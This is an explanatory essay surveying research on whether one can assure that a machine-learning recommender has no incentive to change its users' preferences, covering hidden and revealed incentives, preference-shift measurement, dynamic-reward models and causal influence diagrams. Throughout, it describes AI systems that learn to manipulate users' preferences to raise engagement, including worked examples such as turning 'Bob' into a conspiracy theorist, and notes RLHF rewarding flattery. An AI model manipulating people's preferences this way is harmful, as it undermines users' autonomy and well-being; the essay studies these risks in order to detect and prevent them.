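# Assuring that a machine-learning system has no incentive to change its users' preferences

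## The claim, and what an incentive to change preferences is

A recommender system is software that selects which items (videos, news articles, posts, products) a platform shows each user. Engineers usually build one with machine learning. They choose a numerical score, such as how often users click, and a training procedure adjusts the program to raise that score. The score can rise because the program gets better at finding what people already like, or because its selections change what people like so that the available items suit them better, and the score alone does not show which happened.

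Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, regard the second route as a form of cheating in many settings, including news recommendation. They attribute it to designers who specified a goal but not how the system may reach it. They call the underlying phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's input data, including its users, that the system's own outputs cause. Snowfall shifts the data for a crash predictor trained in summer, but this shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake does induce a shift, and a welcome one. In a recommender, the shift can alter who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. It can also alter what a given person will click by shifting their preferences.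 A preference shift is a change over time in what a user would choose or value, whatever its cause.

### Who claims what

The claim is that nobody can yet verify that a deployed system has no incentive to change its users' preferences. Here, a system has an "incentive" for a behaviour when that behaviour would raise the score on which engineers train or select it. The term does not refer to anyone's motives. Several groups of researchers have published statements close to this claim, though they differ in what they say is missing.

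Krueger and colleagues described two very simple artificial environments, which they call unit tests, for finding out whether a learning algorithm will discover and follow an incentive to shift its own inputs. They presented these as "the first published empirical methodology" for doing so. The idea dates from a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. If they were first, no earlier published experiment could test for this even with an algorithm in a toy world. Their claim is about learning algorithms, however, not platforms in use.

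In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wrote about the effects of recommenders on preferences. They assumed that any recommender will influence preferences to some extent, and wrote that the degree to which undesirable and manipulative influence occurs in practice "has yet to be measured".

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the broadest version of the claim in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They argue that without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable tools for measuring it, "we cannot rule out" that AI systems learn to manipulate people even though no designer intended it. They name two practical obstacles. Outsiders need the owner's permission to study a live recommender, and owners rarely give it because the findings might embarrass them. Researchers who can inspect a model's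 internals, as with many language models, still have no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation. The claim covers more than incentives, since they characterise manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system could therefore have an incentive to change preferences and still fall outside some definitions of manipulation, for instance because it acts openly.

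In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) raise a problem of attribution. They argue that when a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes "difficult to know" whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. In the slides for a conference talk, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (2022), they wrote "impossible" instead of "difficult", but gave no further argument for the stronger word. Their claim is therefore better judged by the paper's wording, which leaves open that a better experiment might resolve the problem.

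Critch and Krueger (2020) come close to the claim in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* but do not state it. They call for a rigorous scientific discipline for recognising misalignment in deployed systems, including systems that might deceive people about it. They also remark that social media platforms already build models of their users to generate addictive features. But the discipline they want is for AI powerful enough to threaten human survival, so reading their call as a finding about recommenders' incentives would overstate it.

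Some of these statements share authors, so they are not fully independent. Krueger co-wrote the 2020 paper on hidden incentives and the 2023 paper on manipulation, and Carroll was a lead author of papers from both 2022 and 2023. The most recent statement is from 2023, so whether they still hold depends partly on later evidence.

### How training can favour changing the user

In the 2022 model of Carroll and colleagues, the system shows the user a short list of items at each step, and the user picks one based on their preferences at that moment. The user's internal state, including those preferences, then updates in response to the items shown. If a list of numbers *u*<sub>t</sub> describes the preferences at step *t*, and a list of the same length *x*<sub>t</sub> describes the chosen item, the engagement value is their dot product *u*<sub>t</sub>ᵀ*x*<sub>t</sub>, which is large when the item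 matches the preferences. The system controls only the items, but the items it shows now partly determine the user's later preferences, and so affect how much engagement later items will produce.

The effect of training depends on how far into the future the score counts results. A myopic system is trained only on the immediate result of each output. In a comment under the essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a co-author of the 2022 paper described most recommenders as myopic, because they look for the single item the user is most likely to engage with right now. Others optimise engagement over a longer period, typically by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and the training procedure shifts it towards those that bring the most total reward. Carroll and colleagues report that this approach is becoming more common, with published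 work from YouTube and Meta, among others.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell based his argument on the long-horizon case. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that Ashton and Franklin quote on their slides, he writes that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) includes a spoken version from 2019, in which he argues that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to get more reward, and that for a recommender this state is the user's brain. The training will therefore favour selections that turn the user into someone who clicks more reliably. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh formalised the concern and named it "user tampering".

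The argument first requires that users in some states of mind earn the system a higher score than users in others. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why this might happen: a platform may hold more content for some tastes, and a person with a strong taste engages more than someone with a weak one. The system must also be able to affect users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that a system whose outputs barely affect people will probably have no incentive to change them, since the attempt would fail or lower the score more than it raised it. How much real recommenders can affect preferences is disputed. Finally, the score must include results beyond the current step. No recommender can make anyone addicted with a single item, but one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually.

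Russell's emphasis on predictability is the weakest part of the argument. The commenter under the essay objected that a system can have an incentive to change users in other ways. It might do better with a user whose tastes change constantly, provided those tastes stay within a region where nearly everything it shows earns a high reward. Clickbait can raise the chance of a click now but leave the person harder to predict later. A test that looked only for users becoming more predictable could miss both kinds of change.

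### A ten-round example

In an invented example, a platform serves one user for ten rounds and can begin with item A or item B. Item A earns 0.6 each time the platform shows it. Item B earns 0.4 once, but it shifts the user's taste, so each later round earns 0.9.

- Always A: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0
- B first: 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5

A program that maximises the ten-round total starts with B. A program that maximises the current round picks A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and keeps picking A because the user's taste never changes. Looking one round ahead is enough to make starting with B the better choice, since it yields 1.3 over two rounds and picking A twice yields 1.2.

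The total of 8.5 does not measure whether the user's taste has changed. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that standard engagement metrics assign no value to preference change, good or bad, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still count as performing well if the user stayed engaged.

The attribution problem that Ashton and Franklin describe also arises here. Suppose a second platform starts with a poor guess that scores 0.4, learns from the mistake, and finds an item that its user had liked at 0.9 all along. Its record is also 0.4 followed by nine rounds of 0.9. An analyst who sees only the scores cannot tell which platform learned its user's preferences and which changed them, because neither record shows how the user would have responded to the later items at the outset.

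### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

When people say that a system "has an incentive", they may mean several things, and Krueger and colleagues use separate words for them.

An incentive is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. In the example, the incentive to start with B is present because doing so gains 2.5 points over ten rounds. Krueger and colleagues would call it present for the one-round program too, since showing B would raise that program's performance over the whole run, even though its training does not count the gain. The incentive would be absent only if B did not change the user's taste, or if the new taste earned no more points than the old one. The textbook setting for supervised learning contains no such incentive, because the program trains on stored examples that its predictions cannot alter.

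An incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The incentive to show B is revealed to the ten-round program but hidden from the one-round program. More training would not change this, because each adjustment to the one-round program depends only on the current round, where B loses.

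A change to the training algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the score stays the same. Suppose the company trains twenty one-round programs side by side, each with its own user, and periodically replaces those with the worst results by copies of those with the best. One program shows B early because of a quirk in its starting values. Its later rounds earn 0.9 while the others earn 0.6, so the company copies it. A process that selects or tunes whole learners by their results is called an outer loop. Here the outer loop reveals an incentive that each program's own training had hidden. Krueger and colleagues observed this in artificial environments, and they warn that engineers unaware of an incentive may reveal it through a change to the algorithm that looks harmless.

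A learner *pursues* an incentive if it performs the behaviour. The ten-round program might try B early in training, record 0.4, and settle on A before it has enough experience of the later rounds. The incentive is then revealed to it but not pursued. Krueger and colleagues list limited capacity, limited data, chance and competition from stronger incentives as reasons a learner may not pursue an incentive revealed to it. If a recommender never shows B during a trial, an observer cannot tell from this alone whether the incentive is absent, hidden, or not yet found by the system.

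In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean something narrower than pursuit. In their sense, a system intends to influence people if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. They say explicitly that this is not a claim about minds, and they find no consensus on how to measure intent.

They also distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. In the example, a designer could remove the incentive by taking B out of the catalogue, or by subtracting more than 2.5 points for the shift in taste. To hide it, the designer could train the program on a simulated user whose taste never changes. B followed by nine rounds of A would then score 0.4 + 5.4 = 5.8, less than the 6.0 for ten rounds of A, so the program would stay with A. The real user's taste would still respond to B as before. If the company later chose among such programs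 by their results with real people, it could therefore end up selecting one that shows B and gains the 2.5 points.

### No incentive, an incentive to preserve, and no effect

Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that lacking a revealed incentive to change people's preferences is different from having one to preserve them. Assurance that a system has no incentive to change preferences requires only the first. They consider the lack of an incentive often preferable, because people change their minds for good reasons, such as sound arguments or new evidence, and a machine should not obstruct this. Suppose the user in the example tires of item A after a friend suggests something else. A program that loses points for every departure from the user's original taste would then score higher by showing items that restore that taste, so the penalty gives it an incentive to influence preferences.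 Which changes a system ought to leave alone is a separate and harder question.

A system with no incentive to change preferences can still change them a good deal. The commenter under the essay calls this accidental influence, as opposed to incentivised influence, and compares it to the arrival of television, which altered how people produce and consume information without anyone planning it. Ashton and Franklin describe one way this happens on their slides. Recommenders show popular items more often, and people tend to like what they see often, so users grow more alike and easier to predict.

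In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt used a simulation to show that removing the incentive to change preferences does not necessarily prevent the change. They trained the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues with an objective designed to remove the incentive to control users' preferences. The preferences drifted more slowly but did not stop drifting, because the simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see. Less obviously, an accurate recommender makes preferences drift faster, whether or not it has any incentive to change them, because it shows people the same topic more often.

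## What an assurance method would have to measure

A recommender can change its users' tastes without any incentive to do so, and it can have an incentive that it never acts on. Assurance therefore calls for several separate measurements:

- the present incentive: how much the score would rise if the system changed its users' preferences
- the revealed incentive: whether the whole process of training and selection can detect that rise
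- the pursued incentive: whether the deployed system acts on it
- the shift against a baseline: how far preferences move, compared with the course they would have taken without the system
- endorsement: whether the users would approve of the movement

### Why one measurement cannot replace another

In the ten-round example, the present incentive is 2.5 points. Calculating it requires the totals for both openings, but a platform that has only ever shown A has a record of just one. Reading the objective does not make up for the missing total, because the data and the rest of the training setup matter as well. Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that a language model can pick up manipulative habits from the internet text it learns to imitate.

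The revealed incentive depends on how the company trains each version of the system and how it picks the version that users get, so an inspector who read only the training code would miss part of the cause. Carroll and colleagues warn that ordinary cycles of training, retraining and tuning might act as an outer loop that pushes a system towards long-term manipulation, even if the company never uses reinforcement learning.

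Evidence that a system is pursuing a change in preferences has to come from its behaviour, and one act is weak evidence, because a system that tries actions at random may manipulate someone by accident. Carroll and colleagues, following Kenton and others, define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A better test might build on this definition. In the example, a tester would stop B from changing the user's taste, retrain the program and see whether it still opened with B. If it switched to A, the change in taste was the reason it had shown B.

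The measured size of a shift depends on the baseline. Suppose a user's interest in politics rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in a year, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a chronological feed it would have reached 0.45, and with no platform at all 0.3. The recommender's effect is 0.3 against the starting point, 0.05 against the chronological feed and 0.2 against no platform. The starting point is a poor baseline because people's interests change even without a recommender. The other two baselines measure different effects, as would a competitor's recommender or one that picks items at random. A group's average can also change when nobody's preferences have, because the group's membership has changed. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that an AI system could shift a group's preferences either by changing enough individuals or by influencing the group's make-up.

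The size of a shift in a user's preferences does not determine whether the user would endorse it. Software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises is designed to change what students believe, and a person might well ask a recommender to make them keener on mathematics. The same person might reject a much smaller shift towards gambling.

### Clicks, stated wants and considered judgements

An assurance method can measure a shift in preferences, or its endorsement, only if it can measure preferences. Economists infer "revealed preferences" from what people choose, or collect "stated preferences" by asking. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reviews the defects of both. It cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person prefers and how rationally the person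 acts, without adding normative assumptions. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning may love the videos or may be bad at stopping, and the viewing record fits either explanation. When asked, people may misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can influence the answer. The paper also reports that recommender companies have widely dropped systems that use ratings, because these predict behaviour less well, so a platform's own records will consist mostly of choices.

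Those records are also incomplete. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) represents each user's initial preferences as an unobserved list of ratings for every item. In its basic example, the user reveals a rating only for the item the system recommends.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences have four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity, and values. A nurse might want to watch one more video tonight, plan to sleep early so that she passes an exam, think of herself as a future doctor, and value caring for others. These layers can conflict. A recommender could strengthen her want for videos without changing the other layers, or it could lead her to give up on becoming a doctor. In either case, her clicks might show only that she watches more videos.

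Asking users about their preferences could change their answers. Kanwal and Tran collect decades of findings to this effect. People favour a medical treatment more when researchers describe its results as survival rates rather than death rates, even though the probabilities are identical. They also express different preferences depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people often value what they picked more and what they rejected less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A survey before and after exposure to a recommender may therefore produce some of the change it records. If a comparison group answers the same questions, researchers can subtract the part of the survey's effect that is common to both groups, but not an effect that arises only when the survey and the recommender are combined.

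*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to deliberately influence the preferences people state so that they fit the mathematical model assumed in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of its outputs. When answers have been influenced this way, a better fit between the model and the answers is not evidence that the model has come closer to what people wanted beforehand.

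Impulse adds another source of error. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. Item *a* holds everyone's attention longer, but some users get more out of item *b*. A platform that maximises viewing time has reason to show *a* to everyone. A user who prefers *b* can teach it otherwise by refusing *a*, at the cost of whatever *a* would have given her in the meantime. When the tastes of other users dominate what the platform shows by default, this pays only if she plans far enough ahead:

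planning horizon > *r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

Here *r* is the reward she gets from an item. If *b* is worth 10 to her and *a* is worth 8, her horizon must exceed 5 steps, and if *a* is worth 9, it must exceed 10. With a shorter horizon she accepts *a* every time, so her choices look just like those of someone who prefers *a*.

Shirali also shows that the threshold falls when users can send a slightly burdensome signal, such as pressing a button to show disinterest. If pressing it lowers her utility by 1 and *a* holds her twice as long as *b*, the threshold in the first case falls from 5 steps to 3.5. A user with a horizon of 4 would then begin to steer the platform towards *b*, and an analyst could mistake her new behaviour for a new taste. The theorem is about an idealised platform that already knows its users' strategies, so these numbers do not apply to real platforms, but it shows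 that behaviour can change a great deal while preferences stay fixed.

### Which changes are wrong

Even a perfect measurement of a preference shift would not show whether the shift was objectionable. Franklin and colleagues distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, but they leave most of the work of defining these categories to the new "preference science" they call for. They also collect candidate criteria from earlier writers. An influence might be acceptable if it engages a person's capacity for reflective choice, if it serves the person's interest rather than the influencer's, or if it helps the person towards goals they already have. These criteria can conflict. For example, a graphic film about the dangers of smoking may serve viewers' interests while doing little to engage their reflection.

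*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots that adapt to their users, likewise holds that to establish manipulation, an evaluator must both detect influence and compare it with the user's own goals.

Ashton and Franklin look for the standard in meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a person may enjoy a film but wish they did not. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so he would welcome a recommender that changed his taste. People also have "preference-change preferences", which are about how their preferences change. Someone may be glad to acquire a taste by learning about it but object to acquiring the same taste through a trick. On this view, causal analysis cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, because the same causal path might produce either.

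There is little evidence about how users want AI to influence their preferences, if at all. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a survey in which 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence them. They mostly objected because they wanted to make their own decisions or were concerned about bias. An assessor cannot tell from a figure like this whether a particular user would welcome a particular change.

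A platform could ask users what they want. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender able to predict an item's effect should seek consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would want to spend on a platform next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. They add that some of these wishes conflict directly with platforms' interests, and that others may be unethical to respect.

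The main objection is that a system could also change the meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin concede this but answer that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant nearby may alter what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might alter both. They say it is unknown how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a system changes its users' views on what counts as manipulation, so that they regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion. Their approval after the fact would then be worthless as evidence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a related process, in which the system's objectives become the user's preferences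 over a long interaction, so the system appears to serve the user's wishes. Asking users beforehand avoids this problem, but they must then judge a state of mind they have never been in.

Carroll and colleagues instead break manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each is hard to establish. Under one definition they review, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Checking foresight requires access to the system's model of the world, and many systems have no such model that anyone can read. It is unclear whether a program that has merely stored a high value for "show B first" counts as foreseeing a change in taste.

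Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish related concepts, classing influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they do not. Asking people is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated their options before and after talking to a neutral or a manipulative AI agent. They gave the neutral and manipulative agents similar ratings.

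Under one account of harm, an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. To apply this account, an assessor needs a baseline and a view about what makes a person better off. If users would have grown more polarised without the recommender, an assessor who treats that change as harmless has made a political judgement. Some earlier work avoids such judgements by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm, but that rule would also classify software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises as manipulative.

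A definition that leaves out intent would count a harmful act that a system performed once while exploring at random, but there is no agreed way to measure intent.

These four marks overlap only partly with what assurance has to measure. Covertness is relevant because people cannot endorse an influence they do not know about. But none of the four covers the revealed incentive, so a finding that today's system does not manipulate anyone would be weak evidence about the version the company selects next year.

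### When the system can change the reward function

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should maximise if it can change the standard by which people judge it. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of decisions made step by step. At each step a system in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which a fixed function determines. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. Their extension, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, consists of

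⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>⟩

where *S* is the set of states of the world and *A* the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function *T* gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, so the same event can be good by one and bad by another.

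To define influence, Carroll and colleagues (2024) assume an inaction policy under which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes the possible sequences of their cognitive states more or less likely than they would be under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. Krueger and colleagues use "incentive" more narrowly. If a recommender's best items happen to change people's tastes, it has an incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition even if the change doesn't improve its score, because every best policy shows those items. An assessor who applied this definition would find incentives in many systems whose influence is only accidental.

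In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob values exposure at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Bob's state at each step determines the reward, constant exposure earns a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two, +100 over three and +800 over ten. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total reward therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start.

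A theorem in the paper generalises the point to a simple class of cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible move from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, then a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to make the change. For example, an advantage of 0.1 per step takes 500 steps to make up for a one-time loss of 50. Shortening the horizon removes incentives of this kind but leaves others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which brings immediate reward but later loses the platform its users' trust.

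No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Which Bob most readers side with can depend on what the action is, even if the numbers stay the same. They may be inclined to side with the original Bob, but switch if the action is encouragement to exercise, which Bob hates at first and values once he has taken it up. The mathematics alone may therefore not identify the right objective.

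The paper compares eight candidates. The table applies them to a case in which Bob starts in his natural state and interacts with the system for ten steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Constant exposure | Rewards moving people into states that score highly |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Constant exposure | Rewards any means of winning the last verdict |
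| Initial reward | The person at the start | Inaction | Locks in early preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed under inaction | Inaction | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with influence ruled out | Inaction | Often permits little except inaction |
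| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Inaction | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make that choice, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Inaction | May permit only inaction |

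Several of these resemble existing methods. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF for language models to final reward, because the judge rates the response after reading it, and flattery or a show of authority can raise the rating. Path-specific objectives, which the next section covers, resemble the natural shifts reward.

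Initial reward can favour changing a user's preferences, even though it looks safest because a system that ignores all later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his preferences, the system keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories, and converts him again if he drifts back to his natural state. In another case, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Judged by his original ambition, the best assistant makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he now values that life at −10 per step.

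ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal and the most cautious. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every reachable cognitive state rates it at least as highly as inaction:

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every θ in Θ

*EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward by the standards of θ, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the inaction policy. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD accepts a policy if no other is better for one state and at least as good for all the others. It allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome. A single dissenting self can block a policy, and the original Bob blocks every policy that includes exposure.

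Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either leaves room for unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples show only that each objective fails in at least one imaginable setting. That setting might never arise on a particular platform, and an assessor would need data about the platform's users to find out. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every reward function and how it changes. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. The argument is persuasive about the choice of objective, but the assumption means that their model provides no way to measure Θ in real people. The model also can't express meta-preferences directly, because its reward functions evaluate events and not changes from one reward function to another.

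### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran accept the 2024 model and object to its most cautious answer. Inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, they argue, so in practice the criterion would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often desirable, and propose to regulate it. In their framework, which they call Constructive Alignment, a system seeks to improve a person's well-being over time but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints:

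- Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's layers of preference.
- Reflective endorsement limits how far the person, looking back at the end, would reject what happened.
- Bounded influence limits how far preferences move from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids increasing the factual errors on which preferences rest.
- Empowerment favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

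Bob's case shows why the constraints must be used together. At the end, Bob is a conspiracy theorist who approves of everything that made him one, so reflective endorsement alone would permit the exposure, as final reward did. Epistemic integrity would prohibit it if the theories were factually false. For a change of taste or moral outlook that involves no factual error, bounded influence has to be the main safeguard.

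Kanwal and Tran define the gap at time *t* between a policy π and a baseline policy π<sub>0</sub> as

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>π<sub>0</sub></sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>])

where E stands for the expected preference state and *d* is a measure of distance. The gaps may add up to no more than a budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed δ<sub>max</sub>. If the gap in the user's interest in politics is 0.05 after one month and grows by the same amount each month, the total after four months is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.5.

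The formula has two weaknesses. It compares averages, so if an assessor applies it across users, a policy that moves half of them to the left and half equally far to the right has a gap of zero, even though it has polarised them. Also, δ<sub>max</sub> is presented as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap, so a policy passes whether it moves a user to that limit in a day or over a year.

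The framework separates the actions the algorithm chooses from the interaction structure designers choose, such as how the screen frames the options. This distinction is useful for assurance whether or not the constraints work. A preference shift caused by the screen layout is not evidence about the algorithm's incentive, and a test that changes both the algorithm's actions and the interaction structure cannot show which one caused the result.

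Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and report no experiment with it. They leave open how to represent the layers, which distance to use, where to set the limits and which baseline to choose. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system. They consider a no-intervention baseline insufficient when a person's existing course includes addiction or discrimination, because a system that kept close to that course would satisfy the limit on influence and leave the harm in place.

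## What causal diagrams can prove

If a designer could prove that a recommender gains nothing by changing its users' preferences, they would not have to decide which changes are wrong. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt take this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They consider it hard, and possibly unethical, to specify which preferences people ought to have, so they try to remove the system's incentive to influence those preferences. Their proof uses causal influence diagrams, which show how a system's choices affect the world and how the world affects the system's score.

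### A recommender drawn as a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out the method. A causal influence diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and its nodes are of three types:

- A decision node stands for something the system chooses.
- A chance node stands for a feature of the world that the system does not choose directly.
- A utility node stands for a quantity that training maximises.

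An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the second is a decision node, the arrow means that the system has the information in the first node when it chooses. No arrow leaves a utility node. The arrows also may not form a loop, so a diagram of a repeated process needs new nodes for every round.

One causal diagram of a recommender has five nodes. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the user's clicks. The chance nodes are the user's original opinions, the platform's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. The original opinions shape the platform's model, which informs the choice of posts. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and both affect the clicks.

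The diagram contains no numbers. A complete model adds a rule for every node except the decision. Each rule determines its node's value from the nodes that point to it and from random factors. Many complete models fit the same diagram.

### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues use these models to define an incentive to influence a particular variable *X*, such as the user's later opinions. An analyst starts with an optimal policy, meaning one that earns the highest expected utility. The analyst then calculates what this policy would earn if *X* alone took the value it would have had under another decision *d*, while everything else still responded to the actual decision. An instrumental control incentive on *X* exists if, for every optimal policy, this differs from what the policy really earns:

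E[*U*<sub>*X*(*d*)</sub> | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*]

Here *U* is the total utility, *X*(*d*) is the value of *X* under decision *d*, and *o* is what the system observes before it chooses.

In the ten-round example, the decision is which item to open with. The best choice is B, which raises the score in each later round from 0.6 to 0.9, for a total of 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5. If the system still opened with B but the user's taste developed as it would have after A, the total would be 0.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.8. The totals differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's taste.

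A side effect does not imply an instrumental control incentive. If every optimal policy made users sleep less, but sleep had no influence on clicks, the system would have no such incentive on sleep.

The main result is a test that needs only the diagram. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. The recommender's diagram has such a path from the posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks, but none through the user's original opinions. Some original opinions would lead to more clicks than others, but the system can't influence them because they form before it chooses the posts.

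A missing path rules out the incentive. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, then *X* has the same value under every decision, so substituting its value under *d* changes nothing. If no path leads from *X* to the utility, the substitution may change *X* but not the score. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, whatever numbers the complete model contains. To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which every node on the path copies the one before it, so the utility equals the decision and control over *X* determines the whole score.

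### What "admits" leaves open

A diagram admits an incentive if at least one complete model that fits the diagram contains the incentive, so only a negative result proves something about the system. A positive result means that the diagram alone cannot rule out the incentive. Any recommender that trains on later clicks will test positive if the items it recommends might affect what people click.

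Whether the incentive exists, and whether the program acts on it, depends on the rewards. Suppose the shifted taste earned 0.6 per round, the same as the original. The diagram would still have its path, but controlling the user's taste would gain nothing. Suppose instead that it earned 0.62. Opening with B would bring 0.4 + 9 × 0.62 = 5.98, slightly less than the 6.0 for A, so the best program would leave the user's taste alone. By the formal definition it would still have an instrumental control incentive, because A combined with the shifted taste would earn 0.6 + 5.58 = 6.18. But showing B would lose more in the first round than the shifted taste would gain later. An instrumental control incentive is thus a weaker condition than a present incentive to change preferences, which requires that the change raise the total score after subtracting any losses from bringing it about. Everitt and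 colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of incentives.

The result also depends on which process the analyst draws. If a program trains only on the current round, its utility node is the current click. No arrow runs from the user's later taste to that click, so the diagram admits no incentive to change later taste. But if a company picks the best of twenty such programs by their ten-round totals, a diagram of that selection has the choice of program as its decision node and the ten-round total as its utility node, with a path between them through the user's taste. An assessor who drew only the first diagram would correctly prove that training gives each program no such incentive, but would miss the incentive from selection, which Krueger and colleagues call hidden.

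### Removing the path

Everitt and colleagues suggest a redesign in which the system is rewarded for the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward, so the causal path through the user's opinions is broken. The model must predict what the user would click if the posts had not changed their opinions. If it learned from people who had already read many earlier posts, its predictions would include the influence of those posts. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would receive if the platform offered that post individually.

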